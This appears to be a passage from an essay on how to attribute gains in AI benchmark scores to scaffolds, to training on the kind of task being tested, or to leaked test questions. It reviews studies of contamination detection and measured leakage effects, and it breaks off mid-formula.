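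Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this. Yao and colleagues found that stronger models' average scores varied less between scaffolds, but their strongest model's rate of fully completed tasks still varied by 9 points. We therefore can't assume that scaffolds will stop mattering as models improve.

Studies also disagree about whether models or scaffolds matter more overall. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues find that scaffolds explain more of the variation than models do in a public leaderboard of agents, after adjusting for cost and benchmark. Both results can be correct because the studies sampled different models and scaffolds. The leaderboard analysis also penalizes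 scaffolds that waste tokens, because it adjusts for cost. In some cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy at about one-hundredth of the cost.

The small effects come mainly from comparisons between mature, general-purpose scaffolds, and the large ones mostly from specific cases where a scaffold suited the model badly. A new scaffold is therefore a more plausible explanation for a large gain if the old one was a poor fit for the model than if both already worked well.

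### What an old model can reveal

Running an old model with new methods can show that it had an ability before anyone noticed. In the LATS comparison, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. An evaluator who had seen only GPT-3.5's score with an ordinary prompt might have wrongly concluded that such performance required a newer model. In a more recent case cited by Starace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more.

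Running the old model in the new scaffold also puts an upper limit on how much of the gain required new weights. Suppose the old system scores 20%, the new system scores 55%, and the old model scores 40% in the new scaffold. At most 15 points of the 35-point gain required new weights. The true number could be lower, because another scaffold might raise the old model's score above 40%.

The new method must not supply the missing ability itself. If a calculator does the arithmetic, the result shows that the model can use a calculator. Similarly, an agent that downloads a fix has shown little about its ability to write one.

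Comparisons between scaffolds also need to match the number of attempts, because five attempts usually solve more problems than one, even in the same scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that five scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, together solved 184 of 300 programming problems, while the best one solved 147. The paper takes this as evidence that each scaffold leaves some of the model's ability unused, but some of the extra 37 problems probably reflect extra attempts. Liu and Han found that a scaffold that alone solved a problem in one run was usually not the only one to solve it in the next. Running the best scaffold five times would show how many of the 37 come from extra attempts.

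A failed attempt at elicitation is much weaker evidence than a successful one. One successful method shows that a model has an ability, but however many methods fail, an untried one might still work. If Nadgir and colleagues had tested GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent, it would have seemed unable to do half of the tasks. Checking the scaffold with Opus 4.6 would not have revealed the mistake, because that model scored 100% in it.

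METR's 2024 experiment has a similar limitation. In a basic scaffold, GPT-4 scored 5% before post-training and 30% after it. METR's better scaffolds raised the post-trained model's score only to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Post-training therefore appears to matter far more than scaffolding, but METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the untuned model. A failure to elicit a capability from an old model is more convincing when several different scaffolds have failed, a larger budget no longer helps, and the old model has received as much tuning effort as the new one.

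### Whether the scaffold belongs to the system

Some researchers object that separating a model from its scaffold is artificial, because an agent needs both. *Scientist World* (2026), which tests AI agents on research tasks, compares combinations of model and scaffold. This is reasonable for a customer choosing a product, who will use the two together.

Training can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. According to *DCAS* (2026), almost all open models that perform well as command-line programming agents were trained mainly on records from one scaffold, OpenHands. Liu and Han report that models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records can score up to 29 points lower in another. When this happens, a new model's low score in an old scaffold is partly due to the unfamiliar format, and the model's weights already carry some of the influence of the scaffold used in training.

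This does not affect every model equally. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the model's developer, describes training on varied tools and formats and reports that the model's abilities transfer well across scaffolds. Anthropic could in principle train Claude models specifically for Claude Code, but Liu and Han found no clear advantage for Claude Opus 5.5 in that scaffold. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

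I think the objection refutes the idea that a score can be split into a model part and a scaffold part, but it doesn't invalidate the comparisons. Anyone with access to a model can put it in another scaffold, often within hours and without the developer's help, so it matters in practice how the same weights would perform there. Testing each model in several scaffolds, including some that neither model trained with, reduces the risk of mistaking familiarity with one scaffold for a general improvement.

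## Training on the kind of task being tested

A model can become familiar with a type of test without seeing any of the benchmark's questions, because its training data may include thousands of similar multiple-choice questions or worked maths problems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call training on such data "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). Unlike leakage, it is legitimate, but it complicates attribution because a model trained this way can outscore an equally capable model that was not.

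Training can prepare a model for the kind of task being tested without looking like test preparation. The pretraining text for Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data, and StableLM 2's included some text rewritten to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing different mixtures on benchmarks, which means the benchmarks influenced the training data even if nobody deliberately added practice questions.

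### Newer and older models at equal compute

To estimate how much training on the kind of task being tested had contributed to recent progress, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues evaluated 56 base models (models that have only been pretrained) from 2021 to mid-2024. They used two then-prominent benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge of the world with four-option questions. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems that take several steps to solve, and guessing almost never gives the right answer.

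They split the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention the practices above, and fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing and ε is noise. The equation assumes that a model scores at chance until log C reaches a threshold c, and that accuracy then rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal compute.

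The newer models' advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Every model was then fine-tuned on the same practice material: about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The difference shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and on MMLU it favoured the older models. Fine-tuning had helped the older models far more, often lifting them from chance level by ten points or more.

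The adjustment also changed the models' rankings on GSM8K, where the average model moved 7.7 places and one moved 21. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but afterwards all three families followed much the same curve. In these families, much of what Ruan and colleagues treated as efficient use of compute may have been the effect of training on the kind of task being tested.

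### Producing the gap on purpose

The researchers also tried to reproduce the gap between older and newer models using only older ones. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice material and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the real advantage of newer models. This makes sense because every copy had practised, whereas some of the newer models may not have. When the researchers then gave both groups further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

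A classifier trained to predict whether a model was old or new from its compute and score was right 65% of the time with MMLU scores and 74% with GSM8K scores. After the older models were fine-tuned, its accuracy fell to about 52%, close to chance. Training on the kind of task being tested is therefore enough to make old models score like new ones, but this doesn't prove that such training is what the new models' developers did differently.

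### Changing the format of the questions

A third experiment is more informative about what the newer models had learned. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually use a "cloze" format. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as its choice. In MMLU's format, the model sees all four options together and picks a letter. The researchers ran ARC and HellaSwag both ways, and did the same with MMLU:

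| Benchmark | Gap in cloze format | Gap in letter format | Gap in letter format after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |

(The gaps are in percentage points. Only those in the letter format before practice are statistically significant.)

The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there is little sign that they had more knowledge. This also counts against leakage as the main explanation, because a model that had memorised the right answers should assign them a higher probability in the cloze format too.

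The argument does not extend to GSM8K, which is not multiple-choice and had the larger gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues quote the maintainers of a public leaderboard, who reported that some fine-tuning datasets included GSM8K, so leakage may have contributed to that gap. Practice on 600,000 maths problems also probably teaches more than a format, so "familiarity with the test" describes the GSM8K result less completely than the MMLU one.

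### Sudden abilities appear earlier with practice

On both benchmarks, small models scored near chance and larger ones improved sharply. To see whether practice changes this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned the older models and tested them at several points along the way. The table gives the compute at which models began to beat chance on MMLU, and how well a simple straight line in log C fitted the scores:

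| Practice examples seen | Compute at the threshold (FLOP) | Share of variation the line explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The threshold fell about 23-fold. On GSM8K it fell about 17-fold after 320,000 examples. The jump on MMLU remained when grading gave credit for the probabilities a model assigns, so the choice of metric cannot fully explain it. The smaller models probably already had some of the knowledge, but without practice only large models could express it by choosing a letter. An observer who saw the original scores might have concluded that scale gave models new knowledge at around 10²² FLOP, when they had largely gained the ability to take the test.

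### Results on harder benchmarks

MMLU and GSM8K are the cases where the adjustment works best. The same study repeated the analysis on five harder benchmarks, without choosing new practice material to suit them:

| Benchmark | Gap before practice | Gap after practice |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
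| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The remaining gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 were statistically significant. They might reflect real progress or unsuitable practice material. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. This supports the view that the practice material was unsuitable for MMLU-Pro, but nobody ran an equivalent test for MATH.

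### What the causal reading assumes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models did better primarily because they had been trained more on the kind of task being tested. In their causal model, which accounts for compute separately, a newer release date can raise a score through this training or through other factors, such as better algorithms. They estimate that this training added 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and that all other factors together changed scores by −0.4 and 0.0 points.

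The GSM8K estimate of zero has a standard error of 3.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6. Better training methods could have added several points without this analysis detecting them.

The estimates also assume that additional practice eventually stops helping, and that the fine-tuning brought every model to that point. Otherwise the newer models would still benefit from having had more practice in total. Another assumption is that a burst of practice after pretraining has about the same effect as practice questions scattered through it. The experiment with the older models supports this, though only for scores on these tests.

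A harder problem is that models can acquire the same skill from different sources. If a newer model learned arithmetic from better general text and an older one learned it from the researchers' 600,000 problems, their scores would converge even though the newer model had never practised for the test. Equal scores therefore don't show how each model learned the skill. The format experiment largely resolves this objection for MMLU, because better general knowledge should have shown up in the cloze format, but the objection still stands for GSM8K.

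### Whether equal practice hides real differences

The vanishing gap is meaningful because fine-tuning did not make all models alike. After fine-tuning, models trained with more compute still scored much higher, and the equation explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores.

Models given the same training on a task can still differ on related tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models of various sizes to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. On the benchmark used for training, the larger models' advantage almost disappeared, falling to 0.014 and 0.026 in the study's units. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments it was still 0.104 and 0.172, about as large as before fine-tuning. Someone who checked only the training benchmark would have concluded that size hardly mattered, so it is useful to also test models on related tasks outside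 the training data.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models equal practice on 24 benchmarks by fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. Model rankings on different benchmarks then agreed more closely. The average Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after.

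The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning had made the rankings more alike by imposing its own order on the models. They measured how well each base model, before any fine-tuning, predicted text written in 2025, after the model's release. This ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (τ = 0.78), so much of the order existed before fine-tuning. For models already tuned to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51.

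Earlier work found that a few components summarise most benchmark scores. In this study, the main component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86% after the models were trained on the kind of task being tested. Some of what looked like separate skills in mathematics or coding may therefore have been differences in how much of this training the models had already received.

Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, distinguishes the model that works best immediately from the model that adapts best to new data. A customer who will use a model as it is should care about the unadjusted score. If training on word problems made the model better at solving them, that improvement is real, whatever its adjusted ranking. The adjusted score is more useful for deciding whether the underlying model improved.

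### Adjusting reasoning models

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended the idea to models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. Ordinary practice sets were an unreliable basis for comparison, because fine-tuning the same small model on 1,000 examples from different public datasets changed its MATH-500 score by over 16 points.

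The alternative method uses the benchmark's questions but almost none of its answers. It first trains the model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer. The model then attempts the benchmark's questions many times, and the algorithm rewards answers that match the majority of the model's attempts. Scores on held-out questions were nearly the same as on the training questions, so overfitting to particular questions does not explain the improvement.

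In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average, but most of that gap disappeared after every model went through the procedure. For a Llama model on MATH-500, the gap shrank from 49 points to 6. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage, so the procedure does not remove every difference.

Wang and Heckel take this as evidence that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task more than better reasoning. But many of the scores before adjustment came from other papers, so differences in test conditions may account for some of the original gap. The procedure is also a form of reinforcement learning on maths problems, similar to the training that produced several of the fine-tuned models. It is safer to conclude that the base models could reach similar scores with little additional training. It is still unclear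 how much of that improvement was new skill and how much was elicitation.

### Why outsiders can seldom make the adjustment

Fine-tuning the 56 models took Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, compared with about 400 hours for all the testing. Fine-tuning initially made several newer models worse, so the researchers had to lower the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When they later used the best of five learning rates for the newer models on MMLU, the difference between new and old models moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

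Outsiders can fine-tune a proprietary model only if the company offers this as a service, and some companies do not make it easy. Outsiders also cannot match training material they have never seen. If a developer paid experts to write thousands of problems, fine-tuning competitors' models on a public substitute might close only part of the gap, and the rest would then look like the result of better training methods. Many newer benchmarks also come without any training questions, so evaluators have to find or write their own.

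### Data ablations

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties with a data ablation, which compares two models trained the same way except that, for one of them, other text replaces one data source. The developer knows what each model was trained on. Ablations are expensive because each comparison takes at least two training runs, and more if the developer repeats them to measure how much results vary by chance.

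The table shows what a single run takes, using the 6 × N × D formula and assuming an H100 that runs at 40% of a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second:

| Model | Training tokens | FLOP | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | about 420 |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | about 4,100 |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²² | about 41,000 |
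| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 4.4 million |

A university can afford the training run in the first row of the table. Hardly anyone would pay to repeat the one in the last row just to learn what one dataset contributed, so developers run ablations on small models and assume the results hold for large ones.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures how much models gain from pretraining on text that resembles benchmark questions. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to the training questions of ten common benchmarks and kept the top 10%. They trained over 500 models to compare this selection with other ways of filtering the same text. The selection matched the results of strong existing filters with 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute, and those of unfiltered text with 4.7 times less.

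The gain was partly specific to the target. These are the average scores of models with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

| How the researchers chose the text | Ten targeted benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar to the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Standard quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The first dataset ranks highest in the first column but last in the second. Leakage does not explain its lead in the first column. In a smaller test, selecting documents by their similarity to the benchmarks' test questions instead of the training questions barely changed the score (62.4 against 62.3), and removing text that overlapped with the test questions lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

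These results also suggest that a "higher-quality" dataset may owe part of its advantage to resembling the benchmarks, because developers refine their filters by checking benchmark scores. But the benefit extends beyond the benchmarks that developers target. In the smaller test, text chosen to resemble the 39 other benchmarks raised the average on the ten from 56.0 without filtering to 60.9. Some of that gain may come from a shared question format, but it is still more transfer than *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* allows for. The essay argues that there are no notable signs of generalization beyond the tasks in the training data.

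### Whether small runs predict large ones

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how far small ablations can be trusted by training 1,050 models on 25 versions of pretraining data, some made by removing code, Reddit posts or instruction examples from one dataset. For each pair of versions, they checked whether the one that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion. It did in about 80% of the 300 pairs.

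Small runs were much more reliable on some benchmarks than on others. ARC Easy gave useful results with a tiny fraction of the compute, while BoolQ, a reading test, was hardly predictable. Measuring the probability that a small model gave to the right answer often worked better than counting correct answers, because it picks up improvements too small to change the model's choice. Fitting curves through several model sizes was no more efficient than comparing models at one small size. The largest models in the study still used about 10,000 times less compute than Llama 3 70B, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about predictions at that scale.

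Some findings from small runs will probably change with scale. The fitted curves in the study of targeted data suggest keeping only the best-matching 3% of text at 10²⁰ FLOP but about 30% at 10²³ FLOP. A filter chosen using a small ablation would therefore be too strict for a large model.

Even training both models in the same way can mislead, because the shared settings may suit one dataset better than the other. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that minor changes to the training settings can reverse which dataset looks better. Tuning the settings for each dataset would be fairer but take more compute. Across 23 versions of training data, they found that using a lower learning rate in the small runs made the results match those of fully tuned larger runs much more closely.

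## Leaked test questions and how much they raise a score

Test questions can leak into a model's training data without raising its score much, so finding a leak doesn't show how much it changed the score. Llemma is an open mathematics model whose developers found a very small number of GSM8K problems in its training data. But *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) found that Llemma did about as well on new problems of the same kind, so the leak had probably added little.

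Most audits look only for the questions and do not measure their effect on the score.

### Searching the training data

The simplest audit is to search for passages that appear in both a test question and the training data. OpenAI searched for 13 matching words in a row when filtering for GPT-3, and for 50 matching characters when filtering for GPT-4. These filters miss reworded questions. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does this, with different names and comments.

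Spiesberger and colleagues collected many such pairs and measured how many of them published filters would remove:

| Filter | CodeForces (contest problems) | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Exact copies can also get through filtering. Even after the developers filtered it, the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct contained at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The developers have since fixed this.

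Spiesberger and colleagues searched for reworded test questions using a program that converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning. They retrieved the training passages closest to each test question and had a language model judge whether each passage posed the same task as the question. Every MBPP problem and 76% of CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate among the 100 closest matches in each dataset. The search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1% of its pretraining data, so the full data probably contains more duplicates.

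In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. With 100 candidates per problem, that could produce about five false duplicates, so a stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs. For MBPP, about 40% of sampled close matches counted as duplicates, far more than errors could explain, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

### Testing a model without its training data

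Most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of it in the model. Likelihood tests rely on the fact that a model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on. A high probability on one question is weak evidence of leakage, because a model also gives a high probability to simple or formulaic text it hasn't trained on. Dataset inference therefore combines weak signals from many questions and tests whether the combined signal is stronger for the suspect questions than for a reference set the model cannot have trained on. The two sets must otherwise be alike, or a difference in style can be mistaken for leakage.

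Another method, CoDeC, puts other examples from the same dataset before a question. On unfamiliar data, the examples show the model what to expect and usually improve its predictions. On memorised data, they add little and can interfere, so CoDeC counts how often they lower the model's confidence.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One part of the study used models whose training text was known exactly. There, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases when it had a well-matched reference set. A version that generates its own reference set was right in 12, because a benchmark contains too little text to train a good generator. CoDeC was right in 16, but only because it flagged every set and half of them had been in the training data.

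These methods also need the probabilities that a model gives to each token, which many providers withhold. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea behind CoDeC to use only a model's output tokens. On open models with known training data, a dataset the model had trained on scored higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time. The method did much worse on leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that should have scored as familiar scored close to material from 2026. A very capable model predicts much of a text correctly whether or not it has seen it, so there is little difference between seen and unseen text for this test to detect.

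A negative result may therefore mean only that the audit was weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest leaked share that a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions, and e is the average difference in the test's signal between seen and unseen questions, divided by the signal's standard deviation among unseen ones. If e is 0.5, an audit of a 500-question benchmark can detect a leak of about 22% of the questions. On AIME, which has 30 questions, a leak would have to cover about 91% of them to be detected. The AIME figure is only a rough guide because the formula proved unreliable for small samples. A report of "no evidence of leakage" means little unless the auditor also states how large a leak the test could have detected.

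A test by Oren and colleagues checks for leakage using the order in which a benchmark's questions were published. That order is usually arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should assign it no higher probability than a random order. If an auditor compares the published order with 99 random ones, a model without leakage has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the published order the highest probability, however easy or common the questions are. The test requires token probabilities, and it cannot detect a leak if the questions entered the training data one by one or in a different order.

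The most direct evidence of leakage is a model reproducing something it could hardly have guessed. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Similar tests, in which a model completes a partial question, are part of the dispute over Qwen models. Reproduction is convincing evidence of exposure, but only for the tasks a model can reproduce. A model can also benefit from a leaked question it cannot recite.

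OpenAI also found evidence that exposure helped models pass tests that check for details missing from the problem statement. It concluded that higher scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure. That is a plausible reason to stop using the benchmark, but reproduced fixes do not measure how many points of a particular model's score came from leakage.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

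Comparing a model's score on a test with its score on newly written questions comes closer to measuring how much leakage raises the score. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems that the data company Scale AI commissioned in 2024 to match GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without help from language models, and Scale AI kept them private at first.

The comparison works only if GSM1k problems are as hard as GSM8K problems, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which the study treated as free of GSM8K leakage, also did about equally well on both.

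Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Factors other than leakage can contribute to the drop. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, although it gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or the model that graded its reasoning may have passed on information about the solutions. Developers can also cause a drop by choosing the version of a model that scores highest on the public benchmark.

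A small drop in score on new questions does not rule out leakage. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. If leaked questions also make a model better at new questions of the same kind, its scores on the old and new questions both rise, and comparing them does not reveal the effect. The comparison of AIME with MATH-500 had a similar weakness.

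### LeakScale

The clearest way to measure the effect is to leak questions on purpose. Singh (2026) did this in *LeakScale* with 2,048 invented programming tasks, each of which depends on a private fact. For example, a Python task might be to select all records whose value is at least some threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the options. The right option depends on an arbitrary code printed with the task, but the task doesn't reveal which threshold the code stands for. Without the leaked fact, a model can only guess, and it will be right 25% of the time. Singh ran every option before the experiment to check that exactly one passed all the hidden tests.

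He then trained two adapters for each model and programming language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. He trained adapter A on the facts for half of the tasks and adapter B on the facts for the other half. Each task therefore has one score from the adapter trained on its fact and one from the adapter that was not, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain a higher score on the leaked ones.

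| Model | Language | Score without the leak | Score with the leak | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 |

All four effects are statistically significant. They were almost the same after Singh paraphrased the tasks (3.21 to 10.31 points), and they were still 2.80 to 5.60 points after he also renamed tables, columns or data fields. Filtering out exact copies of a test question would therefore not be enough to prevent the effect.

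The experiment shows that leakage can raise a score, but the size of the increase does not carry over to real benchmarks. A capable model may be able to solve a real mathematics problem by reasoning, without needing the leak, whereas only the leak helps with a LeakScale question. Each fact also appeared 64 times in the fine-tuning data, which is a lot of exposure. Even so, models recalled only about 4% to 14% of the facts, assuming they guessed whenever they did not recall one. One reason may be that Singh applied the adapters at reduced strength, so the size of the increase partly reflects his settings. He also trained only one adapter for each combination of model, language and half, so the margins of error leave out chance differences between training runs.

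The paraphrased tasks kept the same code, so a model that had linked the code to the answer could still use that link. A reworded problem in a real benchmark may contain no such cue.

### How the number of copies matters

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed near those of models trained without the test set up to about 10 copies, then rose sharply at around 100.

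These models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero at every dose they checked. In LeakScale the code survived rewording, but these models could rely only on the text and were too small to do competition mathematics by themselves.

A single leaked copy did not noticeably change the score, but it reduced the loss on the test set below the level that the scaling curve for clean data approaches but never reaches. No amount of clean training would match that loss, so the copy's compute-equivalent gain is infinite. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from loss is meaningless when the test text has leaked, since the model has not become infinitely better at mathematics.

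The effect of a given number of copies is also hard to extrapolate to larger models, which memorise more from each copy but are trained on far more other text. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies equal about 2% of the training tokens for the largest model in the study, but would equal about 0.001% for Llama 3 70B.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that the gain from leakage grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of training tokens. Four copies of the leaked questions raised the score of a model with 124 million parameters by 5 points. When parameters and tokens grew together, the gain showed no clear trend, but a single copy could still add as much as 3 points.

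These effects appear at much lower doses than in the MATH experiment, probably because the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Weak memorization can be enough to pick the right answer from four options, but reproducing a long solution requires getting hundreds of tokens right in a row. For the same reason, Schaeffer and colleagues could remove most of the gain by raising the temperature, which makes the model's output more random. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little or no contamination.

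### How later training hides or revives a leak

Models gradually forget leaked questions as they train on other text, though not always completely. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), questions that a model had seen 144 times still had a measurable effect after a long period of further training.

The score gain from a leak can also seem to disappear and then return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated versions' scores jumped, then fell back to about the level of the clean versions by the end of training.

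The researchers then gave both versions the same post-training, without any leaked questions. The contaminated versions again scored higher, by more than 2 points in most cases and by up to 4. Post-training on similar problems had apparently made traces of the leak useful again. A developer who checks for leakage effects only at the end of pretraining could therefore miss them.

The evidence from any single model is weak. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so if two models score around 50%, the margin of error on the gap between them is nearly 4 points. The case for revival depends on the same pattern appearing in most of the models and on both benchmarks, and even that pattern comes from only one contaminated version of each model.

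The type of post-training also seemed to matter. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated versions had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on GSMPlus and on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. The GSMPlus result supports this only weakly, because that benchmark consists of edited GSM8K problems, so HumanEval is a better test.

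Post-training does not always restore the effect of leaked test questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, predictions on the test set improved for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of it but got worse for models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models forgot memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve problems. A score could therefore drop after fine-tuning because the model is forgetting leaked solutions, even as it gets better at the task.

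### Reworded questions at realistic doses

The earlier MuSR experiment used far more duplicates than a model would normally see, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to estimate the normal rate. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned three models at this rate, using 10,000 examples that included four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions.

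After fine-tuning on data that included duplicates of half of MuSR, models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than after clean fine-tuning. With Olmo 3, more than half of that difference arose because the clean version got worse during training. The duplication rate is also less realistic than it sounds. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so they used the rate from MBPP. The models also went through the examples ten times, and duplicates of MuSR as a whole made up 5% of the data.

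The effect also depends on the benchmark. Training on exact copies of half the MBPP problems raised scores by 17 points on those problems and 2 points on the rest. Training on reworded copies raised scores by 9 points on the copied problems and 7 on the rest. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one kind of rewording lowered scores by almost 9 points. Much of ZebraLogic had already leaked into Olmo 3's training data, which may have left less to gain.

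### Why an overlap count cannot be subtracted from a score

Suppose an audit finds that 20% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data, and the model scores 80%. It may be tempting to subtract 20 points, but this assumes that the model would have failed every leaked question without the leak. The actual effect is:

rise in score = q × (rise on leaked questions) + (1 − q) × (rise on other questions)

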